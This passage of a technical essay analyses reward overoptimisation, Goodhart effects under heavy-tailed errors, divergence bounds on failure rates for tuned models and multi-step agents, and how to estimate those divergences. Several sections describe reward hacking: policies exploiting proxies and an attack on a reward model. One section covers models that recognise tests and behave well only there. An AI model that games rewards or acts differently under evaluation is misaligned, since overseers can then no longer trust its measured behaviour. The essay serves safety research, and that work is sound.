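| 10 | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.96 |

In the second version, an excellent output is always scored accurately, while a mediocre one is occasionally overrated by a huge amount. A score of 100 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre output. The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the selected outputs concentrate near the upper edge of the range of true rewards where errors occur. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops improving the true reward. Optimisation worked in the first version only because the proxy was as likely to overrate excellent outputs as mediocre ones.

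Dependent errors can also make the result worse than no optimisation. If the errors average zero but vary enormously on the worst outputs, some of those outputs get the highest scores. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to the researchers' first forum post, constructs such a case. It also proves that with independent errors, selecting on the proxy never leaves the average true reward below the base average.

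*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if the true reward and the error are correlated but jointly normal, the true reward can still grow in proportion to the proxy. The paper assumes that the true reward has the larger variance, which guarantees a positive correlation between the true reward and the proxy. If the error has the larger variance and a strong enough negative correlation with the true reward, selecting for high proxy values lowers the true reward.

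In their other case, the true reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the true reward is smallest. If the error's tail is t⁻³, outputs with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true reward of about one millionth, close to the minimum of zero. A lighter power-law tail makes the true reward fall even faster, so the damage from optimisation does not depend only on how heavy the tail is.

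A reader of the first post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, objected that proxy error is not like independent noise. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and its relation to the true goal may vanish or reverse elsewhere. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifeless replicas. An expert's rating of a research plan may be reliable until the plan contains highly skilled manipulation.

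The researchers had already called independence a strong assumption that fails in practice. When another reader questioned it, one of the researchers replied that it was reasonable for a toy model, since some features of a plan raise its rating by making it better, while others, such as sophisticated wording, raise its rating without improving it. The researchers also wanted to show that optimisation can fail even when errors are independent. Their later theorem about KL drops the assumption.

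The objection to assuming independence is valid for the positive results, so a developer who cites light tails as evidence that optimisation will help must also explain why the errors are not concentrated on bad outputs. The objection does not affect the theorem about heavy tails and KL, which holds whatever the relation between the error and the true reward.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama-2-7B-chat. They plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions and computed the *Hill estimator*, which averages how far the logarithms of the largest values exceed the logarithm of a cut-off. For a power law, the estimate settles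 near a constant as the cut-off rises.

The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text were both approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers give more weight to the result on Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic base model than one that produces random tokens.

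Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

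More recent work mostly finds light tails too. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that a mixture of two normal distributions is a reasonable model of the scores for a given prompt. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that scores are often skewed in the main body but close to normal in the upper tail, across various prompts and models. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to each prompt's rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Its tail index describes how much probability lies near the maximum score, so a high value does not mean that the reward is heavy-tailed in the sense used here.

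None of these samples can rule out the failure in the t⁻³ example, where the exploit has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A light-tailed proxy could also have a heavy-tailed error if the true reward is heavy-tailed too and the two cancel out, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

The tails can also look different once a model starts to exploit the reward. Zhang and colleagues say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by sending it token sequences directly, including sequences that decode to nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards had a noticeably heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. But these rewards came from the attacking policy, while the theorem concerns tails under the base model, and a tail can be heavier than a normal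 distribution's without being heavier than an exponential distribution's.

Light tails do not rule out overoptimisation either. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under strong optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) shows how this can happen with normally distributed rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and their scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other half are wrong, and their scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Wrong answers score lower on average, but they make up 94% of the top 1.2% of scores. Selecting strongly for high scores therefore makes the system less accurate, even though both distributions have light tails.

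These measurements all concern learned reward models and do not carry over to rewards from code tests or agent tasks. The reward from a pass/fail code test is bounded, so it cannot be heavy-tailed. A reward for making code run faster has no natural ceiling, because a program that skips the work can appear thousands of times as fast. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes heavy tails as much more likely for rewards tied to real-world outcomes, such as an agent's profits, and for exploits of physics simulators.

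Some training is even designed to produce a heavier tail. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that gives extra weight to rare, high-reward outputs, and tests it on tasks including code optimisation. If a developer tests the resulting model and then optimises it further, that model becomes the base model, and the bounds depend on its heavier tail.

### What a bounded reward fixes

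Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails, so the bounds for bounded rewards then apply, but the range has to be small. Clipping the t⁻³ reward at 10 million hardly changes the example above. Clipping can also create a new error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

A bounded reward still does not protect against unlimited optimisation. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study a *Boltzmann optimiser*, the tilted distribution with strength k = 1/λ. The true and proxy values are continuous functions that range from 0 to 1, and they may differ by more than a small tolerance only on a set of small probability. However small the tolerance and the probability, some permitted proxy drives the average true value to its minimum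 as k goes to infinity. The proof adds a narrow spike to the proxy at the state where the true value is lowest.

This result sets no limit at a finite divergence. If the spike has a base probability of one in a billion, the cap for λ = 0.1 keeps its probability below about 1 in 45,000, and k must exceed 20 before the spike can dominate. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove that such proxies exist but not that training is likely to produce one. They suggest quantilizers as one way to avoid unlimited optimisation.

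### Limiting the reward and limiting the failure rate

A limit on KL divergence still bounds the failure rate when the reward is heavy-tailed, although the theorem about heavy tails shows that it guarantees nothing about the average reward. The loss for a failure is always 0 or 1, and the formulas that bound its probability do not depend on the reward.

In the t⁻³ example, Q has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats and an arbitrarily flawed reward. If the base model fails on 1 in 10,000 outputs, the KL formula limits Q's failure rate to about 4.2 in 10,000. Even if every boosted output is a failure, the actual rate is only about 1.1 in 10,000. Neither figure depends on how large the reward on those outputs is.

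All the failure-rate limits derived earlier, including 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ for best-of-n and Mε for a likelihood-ratio cap, therefore still hold under heavy tails. The quantilizer's limit on average harm also holds if the base average is finite. The guarantee about true reward based on correlation holds only if both rewards have finite variance. However, a large reward gain no longer implies a large KL divergence, and the upper limit of gain/λ on KL gives no finite bound before training, because the possible gain is unlimited.

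The developer still has to decide whether a failure rate is an adequate measure of the risk. If the damage from a database agent is heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence limits how often damage exceeds $1 million but not the average damage. A ratio cap of 10, which means that no output can be more than ten times as likely under the optimised model as under the tested one, limits both to ten times their tested values.

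## Long tasks: how small deviations at each step add up

An agent that maintains a database might read a table, run a query, check the result and decide what to do next hundreds of times in one task. If optimisation shifts each decision slightly, the agent's behaviour over the whole task can move much further from its tested behaviour than it does at any single step.

### How divergences combine over steps

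A *trajectory* is the full record of a task, with every action and every response from the environment. If the environment responds to both models in the same way, its probabilities cancel, and the ratio for a trajectory is the product of the ratios for the actions:

$$\frac{Q(\text{trajectory})}{P(\text{trajectory})} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q(a_t \mid h_t)}{P(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where a_t is the action at step t and h_t is everything that happened before it.

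When steps are independent, their KL divergences add, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The chi-squared divergence plus one is the average of Q/P under Q, and it multiplies across steps because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Likelihood-ratio caps multiply too. When steps depend on earlier ones, KL still adds if each step's divergence is averaged over the histories the tuned model reaches. For the other two measures, the product is an upper limit if each step's factor is large enough for every possible history.

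Suppose an agent draws four candidate actions at each of 20 steps and takes the one that a reward model scores highest.

| Measure | How steps combine | Best-of-4 once | Best-of-4 at each of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | Adds | 0.64 | 12.7 |
| Chi-squared | One plus the divergence multiplies | 1.29 | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | Multiplies | 4 | 1.1 × 10¹² |

If the agent instead ran the whole task four times and kept the best trajectory, the middle column would apply to the entire task. Both methods draw 80 actions. But choosing among whole trajectories requires four copies of the environment, and the agent can't unsend an email from a run it discards.

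Small deviations at each step can make a rare outcome common, so the trillion-fold cap is not just a loose bound. Suppose a security hole opens only if the agent makes a harmless-looking choice at all 20 steps. If the base model makes that choice half the time at each step, it opens the hole in about one task in a million. If the reward model always scores that choice highest, best-of-4 sampling at each step makes it 94% of the time and opens the hole in 28% of tasks. Choosing among four whole trajectories would open it in at most four tasks in a million.

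The probability of a failure that needs only one bad step grows much less. If the base model has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting the database at any step, regardless of the earlier steps, stepwise best-of-4 deletes it in at most 8 tasks in 10,000. But tests rarely establish such a limit, because they measure the average chance over the situations that the base model reaches, and the tuned model may reach others.

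Without that kind of limit, keeping the cap for a 1,000-step task at 10 would require a cap of only 1.0023 on each step. At 12.7 nats, the KL formula allows a failure rate of 100% unless the base failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

### Actions and the situations they lead to

A developer can measure the deviation of an agent in two ways. An *action-level* divergence compares how the two models choose their next action in the same situation, then averages over situations. The other way is to compare occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions that the models reach over a whole task. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which gives later steps less weight, the occupancy measure is

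$$\mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\; a_t = a)$$

where s_t is the situation, or *state*, at step t. About 1/(1 − γ) steps carry most of the weight, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

Comparing two policies by their actions in each state can give a very different answer from comparing them by the states they reach. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller that gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, using a proxy reward that prioritises the cost of insulin. One resulting policy was close to the base policy in any given state but tended to give slightly less insulin. Over time, the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range, into states that the base policy hardly ever reached.

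They also prove that action-level penalties cannot in general protect the true reward. For any f-divergence, any fixed rule for scaling the penalty and any correlation below 1 between the proxy and true rewards, there is a task in which some policy beats the base policy on the penalised proxy but has a lower true reward.

In their construction for a correlation of 0.5 and γ = 0.999, the base policy spends 12.5% of its time in a good state and 12.5% in a bad state that it can't leave. The proxy swaps the rewards of these two states and agrees with the true reward in the other two. At each step in the good state, the base policy has a 0.1% chance of moving to the bad one. If a new policy doubles that chance to 0.2%, the bad state's share of the time rises to 16.7%. The true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations and the proxy rises by the same amount, but the action-level KL averages only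 0.00003 nats per step. With a longer horizon and a correspondingly lower chance of moving, the average KL shrinks towards zero while the loss of true reward stays the same.

The occupancy penalty does outweigh the proxy gain from this change. The chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of states is 0.028, so the penalty under the correlation bound given earlier is √(0.75 × 0.028), or 0.14, compared with a gain of 0.083.

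The theorem depends on averaging the divergence over steps. In this example, the KL summed over the 1,000 or so steps that count is about 0.03 nats however long the horizon, so a penalty whose weight grew with the horizon could also catch the change.

For a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, action-level and occupancy divergences are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL divergences also agree, up to a constant factor, when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect this to change as developers train agents that use tools or hold long conversations. By the data-processing inequality, the KL summed over a full transcript is a valid upper limit for such agents, but it may be much too high because many different transcripts can leave a database in the same state.

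### Testing the two kinds of penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in five environments, each with a proxy that a policy could exploit.

- In a traffic simulation, the policy controls some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. An unpenalised policy learned to stop a car on the slip road, so that motorway traffic kept moving and everyone behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.
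- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- The glucose simulation is the one described above.
- In the chatbot test (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback), a model with 1.4 billion parameters learned from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward.
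- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.

They trained each combination of environment, penalty and penalty weight with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward and its standard deviation across seeds, at the best weight for each penalty. Higher rewards are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

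| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| Action-level chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
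| State occupancy KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | same as action-level | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | same as action-level | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | same as action-level | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | same as action-level | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
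| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | not run | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

The contrast was clearest in glucose monitoring, where neither action-level penalty improved on the base policy at any weight, while the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the action-level results were within noise of the base policy. But in the traffic simulation, penalising state occupancy alone did worse than either action-level penalty, and with KL the results varied enormously between seeds.

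In the chatbot test, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a smaller difference than the spread between KL runs. Chi-squared's main benefit was consistency. When a separate model compared the answers with the base model's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one of them had learned to exploit the proxy.

Choosing the best weight for each penalty requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. In each of the four simulations outside RLHF, the chi-squared occupancy penalty worked best at a weight of 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy reward. The correlation theorem gives this weight when ρ is about 0.98. At any lower correlation, the weight is too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply, so the success of those runs is only an experimental finding.

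Occupancy measures cannot be computed directly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a *discriminator*, a neural network that classifies whether a state-action pair came from the base policy or the tuned one. At the optimum of its training objective, its output equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Averaging the exponential of that output over the tuned policy's behaviour, then subtracting one, gives an estimate of the chi-squared divergence. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, with a penalty on state-action pairs that the discriminator scores as unusual for the base policy.

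To keep training stable, they clip the penalty and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence. This is reasonable for training, but a certificate can't rely on such an estimate because trimming removes the largest ratios.

### Trust-region guarantees

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied how policy changes accumulate for more than twenty years. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of a new policy into the old one and guarantees a minimum performance for the mixture. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any new policy that chooses its actions at random. Let τ be the largest total variation between the two policies' action choices in any state. Then

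$$\text{new return} \ge \text{predicted return} - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\tau^2$$

Here the return is the total discounted reward. The predicted return is an estimate based on the new policy's choices in the states that the old policy visits. A_max is the largest amount by which any single action is better or worse than the old policy's average.

The squared horizon, 1/(1 − γ)², comes from two effects. At each step the new policy acts differently with probability at most τ, and by step t it has departed from the old policy's path with probability at most about tτ. The prediction error at step t is therefore proportional to tτ², and the total over the task is proportional to τ² times the square of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, τ must be below about 0.5% to keep the last term below A_max.

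Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty derived from their theory would make training steps very small. They instead used a heuristic limit on the average KL divergence between successive policies, which usually gave steady improvement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived a worst-case bound on how much performance can fall in such a step. Like clipping, this bound covers only a single update.

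Language models are usually trained without discounting (γ = 1), so the old formula becomes infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives versions that replace 1/(1 − γ) with the length of the response, T. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) work through an example with 4,096 tokens, a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, and a reward between 0 and 1. The classical bound on the prediction error is 1,677. Their new bounds grow as T^1.5 or T instead of T², and the best of them gives 4.1. That limit is still useless because it exceeds the reward's whole range, although they describe the guarantee as non-vacuous.

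A safety guarantee only has to limit how far behaviour can change, not show that a predicted improvement is accurate. In the same example, the KL over the whole response is at most 0.41 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation is at most 0.45. The average of any score between 0 and 1 therefore changes by at most 0.45. Li and colleagues reach their figure of 4.1 by assuming a whole-response total variation of 0.05, which would limit the change in the average to 0.05. Both limits are informative here, unlike the trust-region bound, though neither is tight enough for rare failures.

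Both also require the per-token limit to hold in every context. Li and colleagues enforce it by discarding any training response that contains a token over the limit. They acknowledge that a high acceptance rate is evidence, but not proof, that the limit holds in every context. Their experiments used a limit of 0.05 per token, 500 times the value in the worked example.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the limit should be stricter for early tokens, because a deviation there affects everything that follows. Its method also keeps a running budget for accumulated deviation. Whole-task KL doesn't need this weighting because it already includes later divergence in the contexts that early deviations lead to.

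### Changes outside the model

The environment's probabilities cancel only if the environment is the same in testing and deployment. Otherwise the ratio for a trajectory also includes a factor for each response from the environment, and these factors cannot be detected by comparing the two models. If every response is at most 1.1 times as likely in deployment as it was in testing, 20 responses can multiply the ratio by up to 6.7.

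Tools added after testing are harder to account for. If the agent had no access to a payment system during testing, a message confirming a payment had zero probability, so the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in testing is infinite. Even if the deployed model were identical to the tested one, with zero divergence in every situation both could face, it could still make payments that the tests could not have revealed.

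In a conversation, users are part of the environment. A more persuasive model may get people to share passwords that they withheld from the base model. The divergence between the models accounts for the extra disclosures as long as users respond to a given message as they did before, because the change then begins with the model's own words. It doesn't account for disclosures that happen because users have come to trust the system more and respond differently to the same message.

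An agent that saves notes between tasks can carry a deviation from one task into the next, so a cap of 4 on each of 20 tasks allows a factor of 4²⁰ for the whole sequence, the same as for 20 steps within one task. The factors also multiply across agents. If ten agents work together and an update makes any action at most twice as likely for each of them in one round, a combination of their actions can become up to 1,024 times as likely.

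### Bounding the shift that an update causes

Some control engineering researchers bound the effect of a policy update using the physics of the system instead of probability ratios. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that rely on an imperfect model of a machine and keep a safety margin for the model's errors. Engineers can run the current controller many times, record the largest error in each run, and choose a margin that covers, say, 90% of runs. But a new margin changes the controller, which changes the states it visits and therefore the errors.

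In one of their examples, a system is safe as long as its position stays at or above zero. The engineers' model predicts that a positive push raises the position, but it actually lowers the position. The original controller pushes in the negative direction and is always safe. The model's prediction errors recorded under this controller lead to a large safety margin, and to maintain that margin the new controller pushes hard in the positive direction. With the numbers in the example, every run then becomes unsafe, although the margin was correct for the original controller.

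Their solution is to add a budget for the shift:

$$\text{new margin} \ge \text{measured error limit} + \beta \times \text{largest change in action}$$

The last term is the largest difference between the two controllers' actions in any state, and β limits how much such a difference can increase the model's error during a run. The new margin determines the new controller, so it appears on both sides of the inequality. An algorithm therefore searches for the smallest margin that satisfies the inequality. The engineers then run the new controller, measure its errors and repeat the process.

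In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the margin was meant to cover the model's error in 90% of runs. A margin measured once, on the first controller, covered it in 66.8%. Measuring again after each update, but without a shift budget, raised this to 87.2%, and the full method raised it to 99.8%. The controller hit no obstacles under any of the three methods, so the full method's benefit in this test was a valid guarantee rather than fewer collisions.

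This approach can cover states that the old controller never visited, which no bound based on Q/P can do. But it requires a system in which a small change in action has a proportionally small effect. A drone's motors meet this condition reasonably well, but a database agent does not, because changing one word in a command can determine whether a table is kept or deleted. The value of β given by the formula also grows exponentially with the length of the run, although Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β from data instead.

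## Measuring the deviation and the base failure rate

Every limit on the tuned model's failure rate depends on how often the base model fails and how far the tuned model has moved from it. Ordinary testing can measure the base model's failure rate. The deviation is harder to measure because samples rarely contain the outputs that matter most to a guarantee.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the base model fails with probability ε and testers run m independent conversations. The chance that they see no failure is

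$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

If ε were above 3/m, this chance would be below e⁻³, or about 5%. So if the testers see no failures, they can be 95% confident that ε ≤ 3/m. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

For the company with 30,000 clean conversations, this gives the limit of 1 in 10,000 used earlier. Best-of-16 can multiply the failure rate by at most 16, so the limit rises to 0.16%. The confidence level stays the same because the cap of 16 is certain.

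The limit rises slowly if testers find failures. At 95% confidence, it is 4.7/m after one failure and 7.8/m after three. Raising the confidence level also increases the limit only modestly, to 4.6/m at 99% confidence after a clean test. If the company wants to bound the rates of ten kinds of failure at once with 95% confidence, it can use 99.5% for each, which gives a limit of 5.3/m.

The conversations must be independent draws from the prompts that users will send. If the company writes 300 prompts and samples 100 replies to each, its 30,000 replies cover only 300 prompts. A model that always fails on 1% of prompts would then pass the test about 5% of the time, so the company can rule out only failure rates above 1%. Graders also miss some failures. If they catch four in five, the limit for 30,000 independent conversations rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000.

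### If the model behaves differently under test

The rule of three also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did under test. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only there, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, bounds the possible difference. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between everything the model sees and whether it is in a test or in deployment. This measures how well an ideal observer could tell the two apart. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then

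$$\left|\,\text{average loss under test} - \text{average loss in use}\,\right| \le B\sqrt{2I}$$

The proof again uses the data-processing inequality. The model's actions depend on the situation only through what the model sees, so the information they carry about the situation is at most I.

The bound is useful only if tests are almost indistinguishable from real use. Suppose the model's only clue is a yes/no signal that is right 60% of the time. The signal carries 0.02 nats of information, and the bound allows the failure rates in tests and real use to differ by 20 percentage points. The bound keeps the difference below 0.1 percentage points only if the signal is right at most 50.05% of the time. Santos-Grueiro cites research in which language models distinguished tests from deployment significantly better than chance, and does not present the bound as a safety guarantee.

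The bound holds under two conditions. First, I must be computed as if tests and real use were equally common. If it is computed from actual frequencies and only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, even a model that always recognises tests has an I of 0.008 nats. The formula would then limit the difference to 0.13B, although the true difference could be B. Second, a given action must count as equally bad in both settings, because the proof compares only the model's actions. Deleting a dummy database in a test must therefore count as a failure, even though it does no damage.

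A cap multiplies any difference between the base model's failure rates in testing and in use, along with the measured rate. If testing limits the base model's failure rate to 0.01% but the rate in use is 0.11%, the limit for best-of-16 rises from 0.16% to about 1.8%.

Santos-Grueiro also trained two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to make the setting harder to read from their internal activations. This training suppressed several staged failures, including insecure code that appeared only after a certain date. But in some runs a small classifier could still read the setting from the activations even though the failure had disappeared, so its disappearance did not show that the model had lost the information.

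### Estimating KL from log-probabilities

Anyone who can run both models can compute the probability each gives a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The usual way to estimate KL(Q‖P) is to sample replies from the tuned model, compute log(Q/P) for each, and average the results. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but varies widely, and can even be negative, although KL never is.

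Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps the base model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and the tuned model chooses the first 51% of the time. The KL divergence over the whole reply is 0.2 nats. The log-ratio of a single reply has a standard deviation of 0.63, so more than a third of replies give a negative value. Averaging over 100 replies reduces the standard error to 0.06.

A common fix adds P/Q − 1 to each log-ratio. The extra term averages zero and makes every value non-negative, but Amini and colleagues show that the resulting estimate can have unbounded variance. At each step of a sampled reply, their own estimator replaces the log-ratio of the chosen token with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, computed from the full list of token probabilities. The average stays the same and the variance can't increase. In the example above, every reply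 would give exactly 0.2. The method substantially reduced the variance in their tests on GPT-2 models fine-tuned to write positive film reviews.

Both estimators miss any behaviour that doesn't appear in the sampled replies. Suppose the tuned model answers one prompt in 10,000 with a long text whose log-ratio is 1,000 nats, because the base model would practically never write it. This adds 0.1 nats to the KL, far more than the budget of 0.0014 nats derived earlier for ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻³, but a sample of 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no such text.

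### Why chi-squared and the largest ratio are harder

Chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so a few rare outputs can account for almost all of its value. In the heavy-tailed example, outputs that the tuned model produced once in 100,000 times accounted for nearly all of a chi-squared divergence of 10⁸. A sample of 10,000 outputs would miss all of them 90% of the time, and the estimate would then be near zero. The largest ratio, M, is even harder to estimate, because the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on M.

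An evaluator can avoid both problems by measuring a hockey-stick divergence, which also limits the failure rate. It can be written as an average under the tuned model:

$$E_\beta = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\beta\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is always between 0 and 1, so a rare output cannot distort the average much, and standard confidence limits apply. If none of m sampled replies has a ratio above β, the rule of three gives E_β ≤ 3/m.

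Suppose 30,000 replies from the tuned model all have ratios of at most 10, and a separate test of 30,000 base model conversations finds no failures. With 97.5% confidence in each result, and so 95% confidence in both, the tuned model's failure rate is at most 0.14%. Testing the tuned model directly with 30,000 conversations would give a tighter limit, but people or a judge model would have to grade the replies, whereas a computer can calculate the ratios without any grading.

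However, long replies rarely have small ratios. If a tuned model has a KL divergence of 5 nats from the base model, a typical reply is about 150 times as likely as under the base model, perhaps only because of its style. The evaluator would then need a β in the hundreds, and the limit β × 10⁻⁴ would be several per cent or more.

### Reusing the base model's tests

An evaluator who can compute Q/P could also try to estimate the tuned model's failure rate from the old tests by weighting each base model reply by Q/P. This method is called *importance sampling*, and its estimates are right on average. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it needs roughly exp(KL) samples when log(Q/P) stays close to its average under Q. With far fewer samples, even the estimate of the average weight, which should be 1, is likely to be wrong.

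This is because a typical output of the tuned model is about exp(KL) times as likely under the tuned model as under the base model, so the base model produces outputs of that kind about once in exp(KL) draws. The threshold is about six samples for best-of-16 (1.84 nats), about 330,000 for the 20-step agent (12.7 nats), and 10¹³ at 30 nats. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from f-divergences in general and finds that KL and chi-squared give sharper requirements than total variation or Hellinger.

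Rare failures need more samples than this. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the KL divergence that matters is then the one from the base model to the tuned model's *failures*, taken as a distribution of their own. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. As the problem changes, for example as failures become rarer, the relative error shrinks to zero if and only if the number of samples grows faster than

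$$\frac{Q(y)/P(y)}{\text{tuned failure rate}}$$

at a typical failure y of the tuned model.

Suppose the base model fails once in 10,000 replies and tuning makes every failure ten times as likely. The ratio is 10 and the tuned failure rate is 0.001, so the evaluator needs many more than 10,000 base samples. If the tuned model fails equally often but in a new way that has a probability of one in a billion under the base model, the evaluator needs many more than a billion samples. Beh and colleagues also prove an inequality which implies that the threshold is never below 1/ε. Reweighting only works when the base tests contain failures, because otherwise the reweighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are.

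A shortage of samples may go undetected. A common check estimates the error from the variance of the weighted samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this estimate will probably fall below a chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance, however different the two distributions are. The weights all look small and steady until a large one is drawn. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead checking that the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 1%.

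They also give a case where their check fails. The base distribution is uniform over N outcomes, and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. Every other outcome has a weight of ½, so a sample much smaller than N looks perfectly balanced while missing half of the target's probability. The average weight would reveal the problem here, because it would be ½ instead of 1. But if the target gave the special outcome a probability of only 0.1%, the other weights would be about 0.999 and nothing would look wrong. A tuned model with one rare new failure resembles this second case.

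### Self-normalised estimates

The weight-based estimate D̂, introduced earlier for soft best-of-n, also works for a trained model if the weights are the ratios Q/P on base model samples. Given the log 2 limit of Phan and colleagues, D̂ is then evidence that the model has moved away from the base model. If D̂ averages 5 nats, for example, the true KL is above 4.3 nats. D̂ gives no upper limit on the KL, because with 1,000 samples it can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even if the true KL is 12.7 nats.

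Phan and colleagues proved the upper limit only for a system that chooses among base model replies by these weights, as soft best-of-n does. A developer could deploy such a system in place of the trained model, but it would have to draw n replies from the base model for every answer.

They also give a matching lower limit. To calculate it, a developer places a reply that the system returned among n − 1 fresh base model replies and computes the probability that the system would choose it again. Averaging this probability over many fresh pools and multiplying by n estimates how much more likely the system is to give that reply than the base model is. The average logarithm of these estimates is, in expectation, at most the true KL. With both limits, a developer can bracket the divergence of soft best-of-n using only samples and rewards.

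### Per token, per reply and per prompt

Published KL figures are hard to use because they often describe a single token rather than a whole reply. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B with a method designed to change it as little as possible. They report a KL from the original model of 0.00046 nats in one experiment and 0.00004 in another. Both figures apparently describe one token position, as the KL in their main experiment does. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over a 4,000-token reply.

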